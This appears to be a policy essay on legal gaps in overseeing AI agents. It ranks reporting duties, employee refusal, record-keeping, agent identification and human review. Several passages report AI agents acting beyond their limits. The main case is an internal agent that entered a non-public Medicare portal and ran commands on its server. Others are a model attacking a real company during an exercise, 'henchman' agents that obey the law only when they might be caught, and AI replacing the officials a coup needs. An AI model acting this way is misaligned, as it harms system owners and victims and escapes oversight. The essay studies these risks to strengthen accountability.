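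Copying the scheme for AI agents in general would be difficult. A police officer can stop a car, and the car's authorisation appears in a public register. An agent can run on a rented server abroad, and its user can start another copy in seconds.

### Legal duties for AI agents

The repairs described so far place every duty on a human or a company. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes imposing duties on AI agents as well. An agent would become a "legal actor", meaning the law would treat its acts as its own and require it to obey certain rules, but it would have no rights and would not be a legal person.

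They argue that rights and duties are separable. The law protects future generations, who owe nobody anything, so it could also impose duties on something that has no rights. An AI agent can have duties because it can read a law, reason about it and change what it does. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

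O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt their principals, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Making principals liable might produce henchmen, because liability gives no reason to avoid an offence that nobody will detect.

Their prison example shows how the word "person" can leave a victim without a claim. A warden punishes a prisoner by tricking the medical staff into withholding his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under section 1983, a federal statute that applies to any "person" who violates someone's constitutional rights while acting for a state. He can't sue an AI warden under the statute because it isn't a person. The staff were deceived, and the state is immune. A court might find the officials who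 put the agent in charge at fault, but that would be a different case and harder to prove.

*Law-Following AI* suggests several ways to deal with mental elements. Courts could treat an agent as knowing any information that someone entered into it, and look for its intent in its instructions or written reasoning. Researchers might one day find better evidence inside the model. Legislators could also write offences that have no mental element and apply only to agents. An agent would then break a rule against deceptive sales whenever it made a false statement to obtain someone's property. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice to further research.

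An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so *Law-Following AI* relies on enforcement against people. The law could make developers or users liable for agents that aren't designed to obey it. For sensitive government work, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a test before deployment, and they suggest that Congress could make official acts by agents that haven't passed void. The agent's duty would therefore work mainly as a design standard for the people behind it. The duty would still matter for the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, because that rule applies only when a wrong has been committed, and an agent without duties can't commit one.

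The proposal depends on engineering that doesn't fully exist. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to ensure that advanced agents obey any given set of constraints. Even an agent strongly disposed to obey the law could make mistakes of fact. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, a model attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of the exercise.

The proposal also leaves open which laws an agent must follow, how it should act when the law is unclear, and how to stop it from exploiting gaps. The last problem makes an audit more important, because an agent designed to pursue its goals by any lawful means may be very good at finding rules it can satisfy in form only.

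### Legal personality

Legal personality would go further by letting an AI system own property, make contracts and be sued. The Law Commission called this option "perhaps radical", and Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* lists filling gaps in liability as one reason for it. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that current systems "may not be sufficiently advanced" to justify it. The Commission still thought the subject might need discussing now, in case more advanced systems arrive soon.

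Supporters of legal personality for AI systems point out that it has never required a mind. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, notes that companies, foundations and states have legal personality because it is useful. On this view, legal personality is a bundle of separate rights, powers and duties, and legislators could give an AI system only some of them. Brensing also argues that once a system pursues goals beyond anyone's real control, holding its operator responsible becomes a formality. The hardest cases are an "escaped" AI that its owner can't control and an "orphan" AI whose owner has disappeared.

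Brensing proposes that each AI system act through a limited-purpose company owned by a holding company that humans control. The humans could inspect what the system did and undo the arrangement. Brensing, who is affiliated with the AGI Rights Project, is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

The main objection to legal personality is that it could protect developers from claims by the people their systems harm. Suppose a developer puts an agent in charge of a company that has $50,000, and the agent causes $2 million in losses. The victims share $50,000, or 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost, while the developer keeps whatever profit it has already taken out. Human owners can already use companies this way, but a victim can sometimes sue a human director personally, and a company run by an agent may not have one. Brensing cites a 2017 article by Lynn LoPucki warning that companies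 controlled by algorithms would help people evade responsibility.

Brensing proposes making the holding company ultimately liable. That would protect victims if the company had enough money, but an existing legal person would then already answer for the agent, and legal personality would add little except separate accounts. An orphan AI has no such person behind it, but it is also unlikely to have bought insurance or kept money where a court could seize it. Legislators could require the deployer to buy insurance before deployment without making the agent a legal person. The case for legal personality therefore looks weak for now.

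### Testing whether a repair worked

Whoever repairs a provision should decide beforehand what would count as success. The easiest check is to test the new wording against the same agent types as before, and see whether the failure is gone and whether a new one has appeared. A better check is to have independent lawyers read the files on 50 real incidents from before the change and 50 from after it, and record whether they can identify who is liable, whether the victim was paid and how long it took.

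How to measure whether a repair works depends on the repair. For AB 316, it would be more useful to count how often defendants win by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what their AI did than to count successful autonomy defences. The second count would reveal nothing about the law's effect, because no autonomy defence was known to have succeeded before it passed. For an officer's certification, a company could put deliberate errors into the drafts its agent prepares and count how many the officer catches before signing.

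The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that British roads are safer than they would be without those vehicles. Both standards measure only safety, so they could be met even if people injured by a self-driving car struggled to find out whom to sue.

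## Which gaps bear most on human oversight of AI agents

An audit of a whole legal code could list hundreds of failures, many of which would hardly affect oversight. Oversight here means people's ability to see what an AI agent does, stop or correct it, and hold someone to account. Failing to amend the rule on tyre placards would leave some stickers on the wrong side of a car, but if a bank's duty to report money laundering stops working, the police may never learn that there was anything to investigate.

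### Four tests for ranking a gap

Four questions help to decide which gaps to repair first:

1. Was the human someone who could notice a problem or refuse to go on?
2. Does the gap leave nobody answerable?
3. Would the failure stay hidden from the people it harms and from the authorities?
4. How fast could the failure multiply before anyone stopped it?

A gap can score 0, 1 or 2 on each of the four questions, for a maximum of 8. The scores below are judgements, and adding them crudely treats the questions as equally important. But readers who disagree with the ranking can see exactly where they would change it.

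Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the last question matters, even though no AI agent was involved. From 2016 the welfare department used an automated system to compare people's benefits with their averaged annual income, and wrongly told many of them that they owed money. Staff had previously followed up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the automated system sent about that many letters a week. Blycha and colleagues cite the royal commission's 2023 report on the scheme as documenting a case where automated decisions caused harm at scale without adequate legal control.

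### Duties to report what somebody knows

Many reporting duties begin when a person learns or suspects something. American banks must report a transaction if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves crime, generally within 30 days of detecting it. The words "reason to suspect", like "reasonable grounds" in the British offence, let a prosecutor point to the information a bank had without proving that any employee drew the right conclusion. But if an AI agent closes an alert that an experienced clerk would have queried, nothing prompts staff to look at that customer again.

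The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Suppose an AI agent monitoring a company's network detects an intruder at 2 am and files the event as low priority. The 72 hours may never begin if only human awareness counts, but if the agent's log counts, the company can miss a deadline that none of its staff knew about. Counting the log is harsher on the company but seems better for oversight, since the company chose to have an agent monitor the network instead of a person.

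The threshold for reporting can also depend on somebody's judgement. Hall (2026), in *Transparency, accountability and data protection*, objects that UK law lets the organisation that suffered a breach decide whether it was serious enough to report. Hall prefers the American health-privacy law, under which a breach affecting more than 500 people must be reported to the government, the people affected and the media within 60 days. A number is harder to dispute than a word like "distress". However, the American rules also let an organisation avoid reporting by showing that the data was probably not compromised, and both countries' rules depend on someone noticing the breach.

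The much newer laws on AI safety incidents also depend on someone knowing about the incident. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days from becoming aware of a serious incident, and less time for the worst ones. Under both rules, the reporting period starts only when somebody finds the incident in the records.

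Legislators could require developers to search their agents' records at set intervals, with the reporting deadline running from the date when a proper search would have found the incident. The likely drawback is an excessive number of reports. British businesses already file more than 800,000 suspicious activity reports a year, and an agent told to report anything doubtful could multiply that number without giving investigators much useful information.

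Knowledge-triggered reporting scores 2 each for noticing, staying hidden and speed. It scores 1 for answerability because objective wording such as "reason to suspect" keeps some organisations liable.

### Laws that require a human decision or supervisor

Article 22 of the GDPR, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article exempts decisions based on contracts, explicit consent or legal authorisation, but in the first two cases the person can still demand that a human step in. Britain relaxed its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards.

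An organisation might try to avoid article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee press "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation could count as an automated decision if staff nearly always follow it.

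Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, although two people must usually confirm an identification made remotely from biometric data. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

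These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In December 2026, companies are therefore still preparing for article 14. It will also leave out many AI agents, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on whether it acts alone.

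Requirements of this kind score 2 for noticing or refusing and 2 for speed. They score 1 for staying hidden, because a rejected applicant sees the rejection but cannot tell whether the reviewer read the file. They score 0 for answerability, because the employer or lender remains responsible for the decision.

### How often reviewers catch errors

A rule that puts a person in charge of a system helps oversight only if that person catches mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

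Experience only partly protects people from following an AI system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong.

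In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that such policies can make a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human overseer whenever someone complains.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in the United States during a period when a software fault produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and other records, so they could judge the case without the score.

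This suggests that reviewers' knowledge from sources other than the system's output matters a great deal. A person supervising an AI agent often has little such knowledge, because the agent found the documents, chose which to mention and wrote the summary. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of its permission requests. The figure is consistent with the worry that people stop reading what they routinely approve, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

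### Barrier or safeguard

The White House's 2025 request for information listed mandatory human supervision among the features of existing rules that can hinder AI. There is a serious case for this view, because a supervisor costs money, slows the work and may make the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person tended to reduce performance. As AI improves, a rule that requires a human decision could therefore cause more mistakes.

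People who defend human supervision mostly value it for purposes other than accuracy. An applicant can explain unusual circumstances to a human official, who may be able to depart from normal practice. A supervisor can refuse an order that is accurate but cruel or unlawful, and can later tell a court what happened. Average accuracy in an experiment doesn't measure these benefits, and it gives little weight to the rare disasters that oversight is meant to prevent.

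The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different supervisors. The White House's objection is convincing when the supervisor has only 30 seconds per case and no independent information, because such a person adds delay and catches little. It is much weaker when the supervisor knows things the agent doesn't, has time to check, and can stop the action without being punished. Even a nominal supervisor can be questioned afterwards, though, so a legislature that drops the requirement should name another person who is accountable for the result.

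### Which agent acted, and for whom

The law can hold someone accountable for an AI agent's act only if somebody can identify who was behind it. When the actor is human, identification relies heavily on facts that are easy to overlook, such as that a burglar has one body, can't be in two towns at once and still exists the next day. An AI agent can run as a thousand copies, pass a task to another agent and disappear when the task ends.

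The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, writing with Yonathan Arbel in 2026, separate two problems: linking each act to the human or company behind it, and telling one AI from another. Solving the first is enough to hold people liable for what their agents do. The second is harder, because copies of the same model may pursue different goals and several models may work together as one agent. It matters when a court or regulator wants to restrict or shut down a particular agent, since otherwise nobody knows which copies the order covers.

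Blycha and colleagues promote a scheme that would register each agent and link it to at least one identified legal person. Software would check the agent's authority whenever it acted, and revoking that authority would work as a legal kill switch. They also want organisations to admit only registered agents to their systems, which would give users a practical reason to register.

Car number plates work roughly this way, but a car without a plate is easy to spot, while an unregistered agent can use a person's login and look like that person. A register would also record a great deal about what people use agents for, including private matters such as looking for a divorce lawyer. Requiring registration only for agents that spend money, sign documents or access other people's systems would reduce this problem.

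Identification scores 0 on the first question, because nobody's chance to refuse depends on it. It scores 2 for both answerability and speed. It scores 1 for staying hidden, because the victim often sees the harm but can't tell where it came from.

### Employees who refuse or speak out

Organisations have usually needed the help of many people to do something seriously wrong, and any of those people might refuse or report it. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, and her team uncovered billions of dollars in false accounting entries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected fraud. Britain and the EU have similar protections, and California specifically protects staff who disclose serious risks from the most capable AI models.

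All of these laws protect people from dismissal and other retaliation. If an AI agent makes the false entries, there may be no bookkeeper to become suspicious. The agent could refuse, as supporters of law-following AI hope, but its user could then switch to a different model, and no law would treat this as retaliation. The statutes still protect any employee who remains, so an audit that looks only for broken provisions would miss this gap.

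The need for human cooperation also limits what government leaders can do. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations caused such an outcry that a new prosecutor was at work within weeks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check on a much larger scale by replacing the soldiers and officials whom anyone seizing power has always needed.

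Human refusal is an unreliable check. Most people obey most orders, and officials can also use refusal to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. Under Robodebt, compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned the department's leadership in 2017 that its debt notices were unfair and often wrong, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Taylor could still give evidence to the royal commission later, whereas an agent processing the same files might have recorded nothing unusual.

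Losing these employees scores 2 for noticing or refusing and 2 for staying hidden. It scores 1 for answerability, because the person who gave the order is still liable if anyone finds out. It scores 1 for speed, because most organisations will lose them gradually, one job at a time.

### Duties to keep records

Record-keeping laws often assume that work leaves a trail because people have to write to each other. US federal agencies must keep adequate documentation of their decisions, and much of it consists of memos and emails that officials would have written anyway. If one AI agent does the work of six officials, those messages may never exist. The remaining record may be a log on a supplier's server that the agency doesn't control, and the supplier may delete it.

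The EU AI Act deals with part of this. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that provide or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is short compared with the five years that British banks keep many customer records. The Act's logging rules have been postponed along with article 14, and they don't cover a developer's internal tests.

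AI agents could improve record-keeping, because a log can be more complete than any official's memory. But a log of every action may run to millions of lines and still not include the reason anyone wanted the work done. Record-keeping scores 0 for refusing, 1 for answerability, 2 for staying hidden and 1 for speed.

That gives this provisional ranking:

| Gap | Notice or refuse | Nobody answerable | Stays hidden | Multiplies fast | Total |
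|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting triggered by knowledge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Refusal and disclosure by employees | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Identifying the agent and its principal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Human decision or supervision | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Record-keeping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

### The Medicare breach as a test

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages tabled in parliament:

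| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

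OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Some researchers doubted that the Medicare portal incident was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's own code directed visitors to a part of the site that needed no login. But OpenAI's email, which became public later, described how the model had also made the server carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

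No notification duty appears to have applied to OpenAI, although it knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a breach likely to cause serious harm has occurred. Here that organisation was Services Australia, so the duty depended on what its staff knew, and they knew nothing until 11 September. Even then the duty probably didn't arise, because OpenAI had found no sign that the agent saw personal information or patient records. Hall thinks a similar breach might also fall below the UK's reporting threshold. California's law on safety incidents probably didn't apply either, because it focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

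*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents.

A notification deadline alone would have left most of the delay in place, because most of it came before OpenAI had documented anything. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the breach. If OpenAI had also had to check its agents' runs for intrusions within 14 days, and the check had worked, the agency would have heard by 6 July, 17 days after the breach.

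OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. That supports putting knowledge-triggered reporting first. It also shows why identification matters, because without the email the agency would have had to notice the visit and then work out that it came from an American company's test.

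The case suggests that record-keeping ranked too low. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of stored runs, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If OpenAI had deleted the runs, probably nobody would have learned of any of this. Record-keeping therefore deserves 1 instead of 0 on the first question, which brings its total to 5.

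Human supervision might have made little difference. A person asked to approve research into medical spending would have had no reason to refuse, and stopping the agent would have required someone to watch it hour by hour. The case doesn't test the protection of employees, because nobody had to ask an employee to break in.

The government's own procedures also assumed a human attacker who meant harm. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. PM&C found that the procedures worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one.

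Australia now plans to change several of these rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The offence wouldn't depend on what the developer knew. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If the duty to notify starts only at discovery, however, it wouldn't cover the first 54 days.

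Courts may act before legislatures do. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, developers may have to monitor their agents more closely even without a new statute.

### The ranking

Three of the gaps now score 5. Record-keeping comes first among them because people usually need records to identify an agent or to check whether a supervisor did anything.

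1. Reporting triggered by knowledge. Regulators and victims can't act on an incident they never hear about, and current rules let an organisation stay silent for as long as nobody looks. The repair is a duty to look, combined with a short deadline.
2. Refusal and disclosure by employees. This gap is the hardest to repair, because no amendment can protect an employee who isn't there. Its place rests on argument and older cases, and it would fall if agents proved reliable at refusing unlawful orders and reporting them.
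3. Record-keeping. Storing what agents do is relatively cheap, and a deleted log can't be recovered after an incident. Developers' internal tests should be included.
4. Identifying the agent and its principal. Without this, a victim has nobody to sue and a regulator can't tell which copies to stop. It ranks below record-keeping because a register is of little use for an agent whose actions nobody recorded.
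5. Human decision or supervision. An employer or lender still answers for the decision, and the person affected usually knows about it. Restoring a nominal reviewer would also achieve little. Where the reviewer has independent information, enough time and the power to stop the agent, as the hotline staff largely did, the requirement deserves a higher place.
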